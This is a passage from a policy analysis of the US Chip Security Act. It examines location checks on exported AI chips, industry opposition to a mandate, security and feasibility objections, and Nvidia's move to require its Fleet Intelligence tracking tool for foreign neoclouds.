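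The sponsors have nevertheless moved away from the idea. The May 2025 bill would have directed Commerce to examine ways to change how illicitly acquired chips function, which could have included disabling them, and ways to verify what computations a chip is running. Neither instruction appears in the June 2026 text. That text would direct the department to prioritize reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks when developing stronger mechanisms, and to be flexible where a country's privacy or data laws require a different approach.

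### How uniform the duty is

The duty applies to a chip whenever someone exports it, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. An Nvidia GPU and an AMD GPU in the same export category would therefore both need a check, as would a Google TPU sold to a customer abroad. Sales to allies would count too, since the duty covers every foreign country.

It is less clear who would have to carry out the check. According to the Congressional Budget Office's summary, exporters would have to do it, and they may be distributors or server makers rather than the company that designed the chip. The June text instructs Commerce to ask for public comment on guidance clarifying "the categories of persons subject to this requirement". A chip designer might have to do very little if the department made the exporter responsible and accepted inspections, but would probably have to supply the firmware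 if the department insisted on signals from the chip.

Two vendors could also satisfy the rule by different means. The text lets Commerce require mechanisms that vary "by geographical region and by party", depending on national security, foreign policy and the risk of diversion. Suppose Nvidia and AMD each want to sell chips to a neocloud in Malaysia. Commerce might require location checks on Nvidia's chips, since smugglers seem to prefer them, but accept inspections for AMD's. If the neocloud distrusted location checks, it could buy from AMD instead. Nvidia would then lose a sale to an American rival because of a governance feature, which a common rule is supposed to prevent.

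Varying the check by buyer would disrupt competition between vendors less. Commerce could accept company attestations for chips in a Microsoft data centre in Malaysia and require location checks at a local neocloud, whichever American vendor supplied the chips. The neocloud might lose customers to Microsoft, but Nvidia and AMD would still compete on equal terms for both buyers. The June text permits either approach. The Act is therefore uniform in requiring some check on every covered export, but it does not require vendors to add the same feature, as the mandate in the worked example did.

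Several groups would fall outside even this looser duty:

- **Foreign vendors.** The text refers separately to foreign chips that its requirements do not cover, so Huawei could sell its own chips without a check.
- **Manufacturers that do not design the chips they make.** This protects TSMC, though Commerce could still ask it for information.
- **Chips not designed or marketed for data centres.** A powerful gaming card would escape the rule if its vendor had built and advertised it only for gamers. Central processors and network switches are also exempt.
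- **Chips in the United States.** These make up most of the world's AI computing power, and foreign customers can rent them remotely without anyone exporting them.

Chips already abroad would be only partly exempt. The Act does not require anyone to add a check to a chip that stays where it is, but re-exporting the chip or transferring it to a new user would require one. Commerce could also verify the ownership and location of chips exported earlier, and keep a record of where each one is and who uses it. Rehman wants this record to be compulsory, partly because it could help verify a future treaty on AI.

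Commerce could also waive the requirements. It would first have to consult the State, Defense and Energy departments and conclude that the checks unduly burden US competitiveness and are inconsistent with national security. It would also have to find that its other export powers had failed to deal with a sufficient volume of foreign chips that are not covered. Congress would get 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis. The July 2025 draft required only seven days' notice, but it also required Commerce to first try extending US export rules to the foreign chips. The May 2025 bill had no waiver.

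### What supporters argue

Supporters of the act point first to smuggling. The week before the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted on the bill, prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server company Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). In the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), its Republican chairman, Brian Mast, argued that a country exporting advanced chips needs to be confident they will not reach the Chinese military.

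People who want American companies to sell more chips abroad can also accept this argument, since they may want to know whether buyers have kept the chips, and a check costing a few million dollars a year would protect sales worth billions. Huizenga likewise presented the bill as a way of "scaling up best security practices". He said it had benefited from industry feedback and technical help from the Trump administration, and that it supported recommendations in the administration's AI Action Plan. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House select committee on China, said the bill would make theft harder and protect American jobs and industry.

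The sponsors also appealed to vendors' interest in foreign markets. A statement of principles at the start of the May 2025 bill suggested that better detection of smuggling could allow "increased flexibility in export controls" and larger shipments to more partner countries. If that happened, vendors could gain the shared benefit on which the collective-action argument depends. The legal text offers less. Under the June 2026 version, Commerce must report any recommendations it has for relaxing controls on chips with checks, but it doesn't have to make any or act on them. The July 2025 draft at least mentioned faster licensing for products with enhanced mechanisms, while the June 2026 version only tells Commerce to develop incentives, without specifying them.

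The bill has support from both parties. Its original House sponsors were four Republicans and four Democrats, including co-lead Bill Foster, according to the advocacy group FDD Action (2026). The group describes a global AI arms race with the Chinese Communist Party, and its *Action Alert* (2026) urged committee members to vote for the bill because it would help detect and prevent smuggling. *Pass the Chip Security Act*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, also cited smuggling and the race with China as reasons to pass the bill.

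Other supporters include the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, and the Foundation for American Innovation. Six shipment-tracking companies joined them in June 2026. These companies know the problem well but have a financial interest, since they could sell tracking services to exporters if Commerce accepted them as a check.

Mast, Huizenga, Moolenaar, FDD Action and the *Washington Examiner* all supported the Act by citing smuggling or rivalry with China. None argued that it would make competition among vendors fairer. The provision closest to that argument is the Act's instruction to develop incentives for "industry-wide incorporation" of the mechanisms.

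The difference affects how Commerce should write the rule. If the only aim is to catch smugglers, the department should concentrate on the riskiest chips and buyers, even if one vendor then faces stricter checks than another. If the aim is also to stop vendors from losing customers to each other, all vendors should face the same checks, including those whose chips smugglers rarely want. The power to vary checks "by party" suits the first aim but could undermine the second.

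The evidence for the supporters' starting point is good. Even the low end of Epoch AI's range would mean smugglers had moved hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents into China. How much smuggling the Act would stop depends heavily on which checks Commerce chooses. A signed reply from a chip can show within seconds that it is not in mainland China, while an annual inspection might reveal a missing shipment months after the shell company that bought it has disappeared.

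### From committee to the defence bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Act on 26 March 2026. The vote was 42–0, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*, though Bloomberg Government described it as a voice vote.

Supporters then sought to attach the Act to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill. Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than half a century, so a measure attached to it has a much better chance of becoming law than one that needs its own vote. Huizenga had drafted the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025) to add the Act to the previous year's bill, but the amendment did not become law. His June 2026 amendment was another attempt.

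By mid-July there was a push to put the Chip Security Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act into the defence bill together. Beijing called the three measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The AI OVERWATCH Act would stop Nvidia and its competitors from selling Blackwell-generation chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act, set out in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), aims to align American and allied export controls. The package would bar vendors from some sales to China, while the Chip Security Act offers them only the possibility of easier sales elsewhere.

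The House passed its defence bill on 22 July, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). In November Rehman described the Chip Security Act as still under negotiation for the bill's final version. On 3 December Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed including a group of chip export bills in the defence bill. Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), reported that he had not signalled support for them before. Congress was also examining Nvidia's export compliance at the time.

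Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed, and House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Faisal cited a Bloomberg report that the defence package could appear within days. Senator Jim Banks, the Indiana Republican behind the AI OVERWATCH Act, said in remarks his office released on 6 December that Cotton's export-control legislation was among the measures "baked into that bill" (IANS, *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now*, 2026). Banks was probably referring to the Chip Security Act, which Cotton leads in the Senate.

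Both chambers must still pass the final defence bill, and the president must sign it. Its wording may differ from Huizenga's June text. Two possible changes would matter to vendors. The final text could make reporting a failed check compulsory again, and it could remove Commerce's power to set different checks for different companies.

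## Why Nvidia and the chip trade groups have opposed a mandate

The Chip Security Act has come close to passing despite opposition from the industry it would regulate. Technology trade groups opposed it in July 2025, March 2026 and June 2026, although successive drafts became easier to comply with. In August 2026, Semafor reported that the White House also opposed the Act, along with the AI OVERWATCH and MATCH Acts. Opponents argue that a required check could make chips easier to attack, that the technology is unproven at scale, and that vendors would have too little time to redesign their chips. They also expect that foreign buyers would trust American chips less.

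### What vendors and trade groups have said

The best-known statement of this opposition is Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published in August 2025. Days earlier, China's internet regulator had announced an investigation into whether Nvidia's H20 chips had tracking or shutdown features, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips*. Nvidia therefore had to reassure Chinese customers as well as persuade American lawmakers.

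Nvidia argued that a built-in remote control creates a single point of failure, because anyone who steals access to it or finds a flaw in it could disable the chips. It compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. When researchers discovered Spectre and Meltdown, two security flaws in ordinary processors, governments and companies worked together to remove the danger. Nvidia argued that a law requiring a backdoor would instead force vendors to create a weakness and keep it.

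Nvidia mentioned neither the Act nor location verification. It approved of monitoring software that runs with the customer's knowledge and consent, and wrote that "optional software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors." In *The Chip Security Act: Separating Fact From Fiction*, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes this sentence to argue that location checks would not be a backdoor, but leaves out the word "optional". The omission matters because a buyer could not decline a check required by law. Nvidia therefore neither condemned nor accepted mandatory location checks.

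In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), TechNet and other trade groups wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee about the Chip Security Act, calling its tracking requirements "burdensome", as Transformer reported. They wanted a review of technical feasibility and standards before Congress legislated. In March 2026 the SIA's chief executive, John Neuffer, said the SIA could not support "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms", according to DQIndia's *Semiconductor Industry Association statement on Chip Security Act*.

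The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), which represents 80 technology companies, proposed spending more on enforcement instead. Flynn (2026), in *Written Testimony of Mike Flynn*, told a Senate committee on ITI's behalf that Congress should give BIS more staff and money and let it set the details of export controls. He supported raising BIS's budget by $215 million, or about 90%. More inspectors could catch more smugglers, but they would still have to decide which chips overseas to look for.

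It is hard to tell from the trade groups' statements what AMD or Intel would accept. The SIA represents 99% of the US semiconductor industry by revenue (Isaacs, 2025), so both companies are almost certainly members. AMD writes in *Public Policy Engagement* that it typically appoints people to the boards of its trade associations to make sure they represent its views. But an association has to speak for members with different interests. Mills (2026), in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*, reported that Nvidia and AMD were lobbying to remove or soften the defence bill's restrictions on chip exports to China. Those restrictions include the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would ban some sales outright, so a vendor could oppose them without objecting to location checks.

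### Whether a check makes a chip easier to attack

The security objection is strongest against a kill switch. A function that disables chips is dangerous even when it works as designed, because anyone who steals the credentials can use it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warned in July 2025 that such misuse could endanger lives if the chips supported health care or critical infrastructure without an adequate backup. If offline licensing makes a chip stop when its licence lapses, an attacker could also stop it just by blocking the renewal.

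The center also worries about location checks. The US government and its allies use the same chips that vendors export, so an attacker who found a flaw in the check might use it to locate sensitive systems or break into them. Some flawed chips would stay in use long after the rules had changed.

A signed reply to a timing challenge exposes much less than a kill switch does, because neither the challenge nor the reply contains a command to change what the chip is doing. Many of the known attacks would deceive the verifier without harming the owner. For example, a smuggler might extract a chip's secret key, put it on a computer in Malaysia and send the chip to China. O'Gara and colleagues warn that this would undermine the whole scheme. An owner could also delay the replies to make a chip's location less certain.

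An outsider could flood a landmark server with traffic, so that replies from honest owners' chips arrive late or not at all. That might lead to an unnecessary inspection, but it would not give the attacker control of any chip.

The chip itself would still face some risk, because firmware that answers outside messages can contain programming errors that an attacker might exploit to run other code. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that location checks would use the secure channels that already carry remote attestation. This is persuasive for a data centre that is already online, but less so for one that its operator has deliberately cut off from outside networks, where opening a connection would create a new route for attackers. Inspecting those data centres instead would avoid that risk.

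A list of chip locations might attract thieves more than the chips themselves. The delay-based check reveals only a rough area, but the June 2026 text from the U.S. House of Representatives would let the Commerce Department keep a record of each exported chip's location and user. Anyone who stole that record could learn which foreign organisations hold the most computing power. The Action Fund says location data would stay with companies unless they found a problem. The June text does not guarantee this, because Commerce could require companies to supply any information needed for the record.

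The center also expects the Act to slow chips down by adding components, power use and processing. Some hardware features may do that, but a location check is unlikely to slow a chip noticeably. If a chip spent a hundredth of a second each day signing a reply, that would take about a ten-millionth of its time.

Supporters overstate the legal protection against more dangerous features. The Action Fund says the Act forbids kill switches and backdoors, and CSIS also describes a prohibition, but the clause on kill switches is weaker than a ban. The June text adds a safeguard by requiring Commerce to analyse whether the later, stronger mechanisms could introduce new vulnerabilities and to estimate how much it would cost to defeat them. Commerce does not have to do this analysis for the first checks, though it must consult cybersecurity experts.

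### Whether the method is ready for wide use

In their July 2025 letter, the trade groups objected that engineers had demonstrated location checks only under controlled conditions. The Act would apply to chips all over the world, and some of their owners would try to cheat. The groups also pointed out that many data centres have an unreliable outside connection or none at all.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund calls the demand for proof at global scale a "Catch-22", because the industry opposes deployment and then cites the lack of deployment as evidence against the technology. This objection is fair about scale, since nobody can show that a system works on millions of exported chips without first installing it on them.

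Google's tracking of AI chips across its own data centres is some evidence that a location system can work at scale. It does not meet the demand for tests against cheating, because Google has no reason to deceive itself. A laboratory could run those tests with just a few dozen chips, by asking skilled attackers to extract the keys or fake the chips' replies.

The number of chips could cause difficulties even if the measurements were accurate. Suppose the rule covered a million chips abroad, and 1% of them failed to respond each month because of repairs or network faults. Companies would have to account for 10,000 chips a month, while the Congressional Budget Office expects BIS to need only about ten more staff. Many of these chips would probably be in the same few buildings, so one explanation might cover hundreds of them. The June text would also require any reporting duty to allow reasonable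 time to verify or repair a failed check.

Some of the doubts about accuracy concern methods that Commerce need not choose. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy considers a system easy to fool if the chip reports its own position, as with GPS, or if the system infers the position from the surrounding network. It objects to delay-based checks because they are complex and often cannot pinpoint a location. Export enforcement does not need that precision if a reply is fast enough to show that the chip is not in mainland China.

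The Action Fund claims the method is accurate to about 50 miles (80 km), but it is likely to be less precise. At the speed of light in fibre, confirming that a chip is within 80 km of a server requires a signed reply within 0.8 milliseconds. The server would have to be close by, and the chip would have almost no time to compute its signature.

The SIA's phrase "potentially infeasible" is harder to defend. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Foster said Nvidia, an SIA member, had told him privately that it could implement the measures. The SIA's objection was also to on-chip mechanisms, but the committee approved a version that same month under which inspections or company attestations could be enough.

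The June text gives the trade groups part of the review they asked for. Commerce would have about seven months to assess possible checks and recommend some that are technically feasible and cost-effective. But the groups wanted a review before Congress decided whether to impose a requirement, and under the Act the assessment would help decide only which checks to require.

### Whether vendors would have enough time

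The May 2025 bill would have required location verification within 180 days, while a major change to a chip's design usually takes two to three years. A vendor that needed new hardware could not have met that deadline and would have had to stop exporting the affected chips or hope for a delay.

Supporters reply that firmware would be enough. Nvidia's processors already contain the necessary key, and Transformer cites an IAPS estimate that the system could be operating in as little as six months. The original deadline was 180 days, so even this optimistic estimate left no time for a failed test or a late start. The industry's complaint about that deadline was reasonable whether or not chips needed a redesign.

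The complaint became much weaker when the July 2025 draft allowed a year and accepted inspections, which require no change to the chip. The House Rules Committee's copy is dated 15 July, six days before the trade groups' letter, so the groups may not have seen the new wording. Rehman assumes that industry pressure, mainly from the SIA, lengthened the deadlines, but she offers no direct evidence.

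Hardware deadlines could become a problem again. The June text gives Commerce at most two years to require stronger mechanisms, but it does not guarantee vendors two years to prepare. If Commerce chose a feature that needed new circuits, even the full two years would give vendors only the shortest normal time for a redesign. The clause on physical changes offers some protection, but it covers location verification, not every kind of hardware feature.

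### The commercial objection

The fourth claim could be true even if location checks were safe, accurate and easy to install. Neuffer said that rushing to require unproven features "risks undermining global trust in American semiconductor technologies". The Center for Cybersecurity Policy expects some countries to turn to other suppliers, including Chinese ones. Before the committee vote, Flynn predicted in DQIndia that Chinese companies would advertise their products as "tracking-free". Foreign buyers would then choose between faster American chips and Chinese ones they might consider more private.

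Supporters expect the opposite. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that without location checks, the US must either restrict exports broadly or tolerate smuggling. Broad restrictions would push buyers towards Chinese technology, and checks could let trusted countries import more American chips. The six shipment-tracking companies that support the Act told congressional leaders that it would make American chip companies more competitive, according to ProPakistani's *US to Location Track AI Chips to Prevent China Exports* (2026).

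To show how much is at stake, Flynn cited an SIA figure in his testimony that about three-quarters of the US semiconductor industry's 2023 sales were outside the country. That figure covers all chips. AI chip sales depend less on foreign buyers, since about 72% of the world's AI computing power is in the United States.

### Why large vendors might oppose a rule that could help them

The SIA objects to "blanket mandates", and the large vendors have not publicly contradicted it. Yet according to the collective-action argument, a rule that binds every American vendor could leave all of them better off. Either they see a drawback that the argument omits, or they expect less benefit from such a rule.

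The SIA's opposition is imperfect evidence of what Nvidia would gain or lose from a mandate. Isaacs says that the association also represents nearly two-thirds of non-US chip firms, and many of its members sell no AI accelerators. A maker of car chips would gain little from keeping foreign markets open to Nvidia, and might fear that similar rules would apply to its own products. Transformer reports that Nvidia has resisted endorsing the Act, but Nvidia's August 2025 statement condemned only kill switches and backdoors.

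Vendors may expect a rule to send many buyers to non-US makers. In the worked example, where two vendors each earn 100, a common rule stops benefiting them once each loses more than 14 this way. Vendors know their customers well, so their forecast deserves some weight. But an industry that disliked a rule for other reasons would probably also predict lost sales.

The industry has opposed other export bills too. In September 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) expressed "serious concerns" about the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority over some foreign ones and was not about governance features. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the tech industry significantly opposed all three chip bills before Congress, though the lobbying differed from bill to bill. The industry might oppose a mandate as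 one more export limit, even if few buyers minded location checks.

Supporters of the Act suspect that vendors oppose it because they profit from chips that smugglers later take to China. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes David Sacks, whom it describes as the White House AI czar, as saying that companies "turn a blind eye" to smuggling because it is profitable. The fund also cites an estimate that smugglers moved 140,000 chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, to China in 2024. Even if Nvidia had received the full $7 billion, that would have been only about 5% of its revenue over roughly the same period.

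A loss of that size would not reverse the result of the worked example. If a rule cost each vendor another 5 in diverted sales, each would earn 104 instead of 109, still more than 100. Nvidia would lose less if it could sell the same chips to other buyers. Nearly all smuggled AI chips seem to be Nvidia's, so the loss of diverted sales does little to explain why trade groups with dozens of other members object. It may add to Nvidia's reluctance without being the main cause.

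Fear of stricter duties is more plausible, because the opponents have pointed to specific ones. Flynn objected that the version of the Act before the committee raised the possibility of "workload verification methods", which could reveal what tasks a chip was running. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy pointed to proposals from researchers at RAND and CNAS in January 2024, which included offline licences and limits on which other chips a chip could communicate with. Export Compliance Daily reported that some technology policy experts also feared location tracking would lead to more intrusive features.

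The sponsors have since removed the instruction to study workload checks, but under the June text, Commerce would still be considering stronger mechanisms for years. If the Act became law in December 2026, Commerce would have to assess them by the end of 2028 and again in each of the next three years. A requirement based on the last assessment could come as late as the end of 2033.

The prospect of stricter duties could lead a vendor to oppose a rule that would otherwise benefit it. In the worked example, the rule raises a vendor's earnings from 100 to 109. If stricter duties would reduce them to 80, the rule is worth accepting only if the chance of those duties is below about 31%. This threshold assumes that stricter duties could not be imposed without the Act. But Commerce can already attach conditions to export licences, so a vendor should count only the extra risk that the Act creates.

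The collective-action argument may also be wrong about the benefit. Its fifth premise is that every vendor would gain if all acted together, and the industry's opposition is evidence against that. The opposition is little evidence against the first four premises, which explain why a vendor would not add the feature alone, because a vendor could accept all four and still prefer that nobody added it.

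Vendors get that gain only if the government would otherwise close markets because of smuggling. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Transformer that location verification makes sense only if the US government cares about restricting China's access to chips, and that it might not care for much longer. A vendor that agreed with him would see little reason to spend money on preventing new restrictions. The progress of the AI OVERWATCH Act now suggests that the government still cares, but the Chip Security Act does not guarantee vendors easier exports in return for checks.

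The industry's behaviour fits better with doubts about the benefit and with fear of later duties than with the technical objections. The SIA continued to oppose the Act after its sponsors doubled the first deadline and allowed inspections. If Congress also barred kill switches and guaranteed easier exports for chips with checks, continued opposition would be stronger evidence that vendors expect to lose their foreign buyers.

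## Whether vendors act without a law: Nvidia's record since 2025

While its trade association was opposing a mandate, Nvidia was building software of the kind a mandate might require. In December 2025 it announced an optional tool, now called Fleet Intelligence, that can indicate which country a chip is in. On 30 November 2026 it said it would make the tool compulsory for neoclouds outside the United States, though no law required this. The claim that no vendor will add a governance feature alone is therefore false if taken literally, and the exception is the largest vendor. How much this weakens the collective-action argument depends on how many chips the requirement covers and why Nvidia imposed it.

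### How an optional tool became compulsory

Nvidia first presented the software as a maintenance tool. *Opt-In NVIDIA Software Enables Data Center Fleet Management* described a service that customers would install themselves to monitor their GPUs for overheating, errors, power spikes and inconsistent settings. The software could read data from a chip but not change how it ran. The post did not mention smuggling, but Nvidia told the hardware news site Wccftech that the software helped indicate which country a chip was operating in, and that the company had already demonstrated the technology in private. Tom's Hardware noted that Nvidia could not switch off a chip that turned up in China, though it could probably use the data to work out how the chip got there.

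Nvidia made the tool generally available, free of charge, in May 2026. According to *Introducing NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence for Real-Time GPU Fleet Visibility and Optimization*, a small program on each server, called an agent, sends data to a cloud service run by Nvidia. Customers see the results on a dashboard, grouped by site. The service also checks the GPUs by remote attestation, daily or on demand. The agent collects signed measurements of each GPU's state, and Nvidia compares them with expected values and returns a pass or fail.

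A pass shows that the chip is a genuine Nvidia GPU with unaltered firmware, but not where the chip is. To locate it, the system relies on data from the server and on communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). This sounds like the delay-based check that researchers have proposed, but Nvidia did not explain in its May description how the location check is tied to the check on the chip itself. If the GPU signs each timed reply, an owner would have to extract its key to fake its location. If only the agent on the server replies, the owner might be able to run the agent in Malaysia and the chips somewhere else.

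Attestation also works only on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Fleet Intelligence can monitor older Hopper chips, including the H100, but without the cryptographic check, so many of the chips already abroad would get weaker monitoring. The limit is probably in the software rather than the hardware, since engineers have demonstrated signed location checks on H100s.

The first sign of compulsion came in early November. Computing providers in Southeast Asia would have to register with Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, which relayed a Bloomberg report. As described, the requirement was closer to a reward for joining than to a mandate, because a provider that disliked monitoring could give up partner status and still buy chips.

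Nvidia went further on 30 November, when it said in *NVIDIA Announces Expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance Programs* that it "will require" Fleet Intelligence for neoclouds outside the US, so that customers can verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits.

### Who must use it and who sees the data

The requirement covers companies like Megaspeed, but not American neoclouds with sites abroad, the foreign data centres of companies such as Microsoft, or foreign universities and businesses that run their own chips. Nvidia did not define "neocloud", so it has some room to decide which companies count as one.

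Some of the main smuggling routes therefore fall outside the requirement. A shell company set up to smuggle chips has no rental business, so it would not have to use the tool unless it posed as a neocloud. Kondi found signs that restricted chips were reaching China through universities, which would not have to use the tool either. Nvidia still relies on vetting these buyers before a sale and visiting them afterwards. It said on 30 November that it would continue to check customers' sites.

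Nvidia announced no start date or penalty. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) noted that Nvidia also did not say which chip generations it would include or what would happen to a neocloud that refused. The obvious sanction is to stop selling to that neocloud, which would worry one planning to expand but not a smuggler who already has all the chips he wants.

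Customers see their own data on the dashboard, and Nvidia receives it through its cloud service. BIS can use the data in audits, but Voltgrid News found no statement on whether the bureau would get any outside audits. If officials see the records only after opening an audit, the tool makes each audit faster but does not help them choose whom to audit. It would also help with that choice if Nvidia warned BIS whenever a group of chips stopped reporting.

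Receiving the data also weakens Nvidia's legal protection. Once its servers hold evidence that a customer's chips have moved, Nvidia will find it harder to claim that it did not know, while a rival without such a tool could still make that claim.

The tool reports only on chips that a customer has enrolled, so much of its value would come from comparing enrolments with sales records. If Nvidia had required Megaspeed to enrol every chip, the roughly 50,000 that its auditors could not at first find would have shown up as a gap between the two, without any warehouse visits. This gap would not have proved smuggling, because chips still in boxes do not report either, but the auditors would have known how many chips to ask for.

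### How many chips it covers

Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence covers over 100,000 data-centre GPUs and that the number is growing. Megaspeed alone reportedly imported more chips than that. Nvidia's own cloud service, DGX Cloud, runs on hundreds of thousands of GPUs.

Nvidia did not publish the total number of its GPUs in use, so the share is a rough estimate. Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi. A Blackwell GPU counts as roughly 2.5 H100s, so that would be about 1.2 million GPUs if all of them were Blackwells. At the same pace, Nvidia would ship about 4.7 million in the four quarters ending in September 2026.

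100,000 ÷ 4,700,000 ≈ 2%

The true share is probably lower. The estimate leaves out every chip Nvidia sold before October 2025, and it assumes that sales did not grow afterwards. Some of the chips shipped in that first quarter were also Hoppers, which each provide less computing power, so the number of GPUs was higher than 1.2 million. The share would be higher mainly if shipments were overestimated. If Nvidia shipped only half as much as Voronoi's figures imply, the share would be about 4%.

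Chips abroad are the ones that matter for export control. About 28% of the world's AI computing power is outside the United States. If Nvidia's chips followed that pattern, about 1.3 million of the 4.7 million would be in other countries, and Fleet Intelligence would cover at most 8% of them. Coverage would reach 8% only if every monitored GPU were abroad, which is unlikely because the tool's early users included Lambda, an American cloud company.

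These figures describe mostly voluntary use. The new requirement could raise them a lot because neoclouds buy chips in bulk. The size of the increase depends on how many GPUs foreign neoclouds hold and whether Nvidia applies the requirement to GPUs it has already sold them.

### What Foster says Nvidia told him

Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Chip Security Act, says Nvidia has known for some time that it could implement the safeguards the Act would require. He told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that when the subject came up in private technical discussions, Nvidia's representatives told him "yeah, of course we can do this." They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm his account, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026).

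Foster wants the Act to pass, so he has an interest in making its requirements sound easy to meet. His account is also vague about which requirements Nvidia meant, and Nvidia would be admitting much less by saying that inspections were possible than by saying that signals from millions of chips were. Still, his account fits what Nvidia has done. The company says it had demonstrated location technology before the end of 2025, and it now plans to require a whole class of customers to use it.

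If the account is right, technical difficulty does not explain why Nvidia kept the tool optional for most of a year. Foster said he did not ask why the company was not adopting such tools voluntarily. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) reports that he also intends to introduce a stricter bill in 2027, which would require an advanced GPU to have a valid licence before it could connect. His plan gives some support to vendors who fear that accepting location checks would lead to more intrusive duties.

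### Why Nvidia moved

Nvidia may be so dominant that it gains enough from open markets to act without its rivals, as Olson's theory allows. The software cost it little extra, because it drew on tools and experience from running its own GPUs. A rule that BIS issued in November may also have made the gain more direct. Companies now need a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). If officials approve sales more readily when the seller can check on the chips afterwards, the tool helps Nvidia's own sales and not AMD's, and there is no collective-action problem to solve. One Nvidia reseller told Martin that it would adopt the tool if that helped to get its customers approved, but BIS has not promised that using the tool will help.

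Dominance cannot explain the timing, though. Nvidia was just as dominant in December 2025, when it made the tool optional.

A second explanation is the threat of a law. Nvidia announced the software seven months after the Chip Security Act was introduced, and by the time it made the software compulsory for neoclouds, Congress was negotiating over the Act as part of the defence bill. A company with a working tool can argue that Congress doesn't need to legislate. If Congress does so anyway, the company can ask the Commerce Department to accept the tool as one of the permitted checks, so that it doesn't have to build a different one.

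But the threat had been serious for months before Nvidia went this far. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Act in March 2026, and Nvidia released the tool in May without requiring anyone to use it. In October, MIT Technology Review asked whether Fleet Intelligence could prevent smuggling. Nvidia did not answer directly but sent a statement, quoted by Bot Mutiny, that called diversion "insignificant" and "a drop in the bucket" beside the computing power China already had. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so the statement understated the problem. It also fit poorly with Nvidia's effort to persuade Congress that it had smuggling under control.

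The third explanation, scrutiny of Nvidia's export compliance, fits the dates best:

- **12 November:** Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive amid questions about Megaspeed and his relationship with Alice Huang, a former executive there.
- **17 November:** Nvidia's board set up a committee to oversee national security and export controls. Prickett (2026), in *Nvidia clamps down on export rules*, linked it to those questions.
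- **23 November:** The board reinstated Huang.
- **30 November:** Nvidia announced the requirement for neoclouds.
- **1 December:** House lawmakers questioned Huang behind closed doors for more than 11 hours, according to Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*.
- **3 December:** Huang testified in public before the Senate Banking Committee.

In the 30 November announcement, Nvidia also created the post of chief compliance officer, had its chief security officer report directly to Huang, and appointed a vice president to lead a new national security team. Companies do these things when investigators are asking how they supervise their sales. The requirement also applies to the kind of customer that lawmakers were asking about. *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg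 saw the overhaul as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls.

Nvidia's account of smuggling changed too. Weeks after the company called diversion insignificant, Huang told the Senate committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls and said he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips.

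The condition for cloud partners in Southeast Asia fits this explanation less well, because Bloomberg reported it before Huang resigned. But scrutiny had begun much earlier. The audit of Megaspeed took place around the time Nvidia announced the software. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate committee, said members of both parties had been raising concerns about smuggling for several months (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

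Most of the visible pressure on Nvidia came from Congress. Asked whether anyone in the federal government had questioned him about chip smuggling, Huang said "Not that I recall," according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*. He added that, to his knowledge, no law enforcement agency had asked him to preserve or hand over records. Scott made that demand of Nvidia at the hearing.

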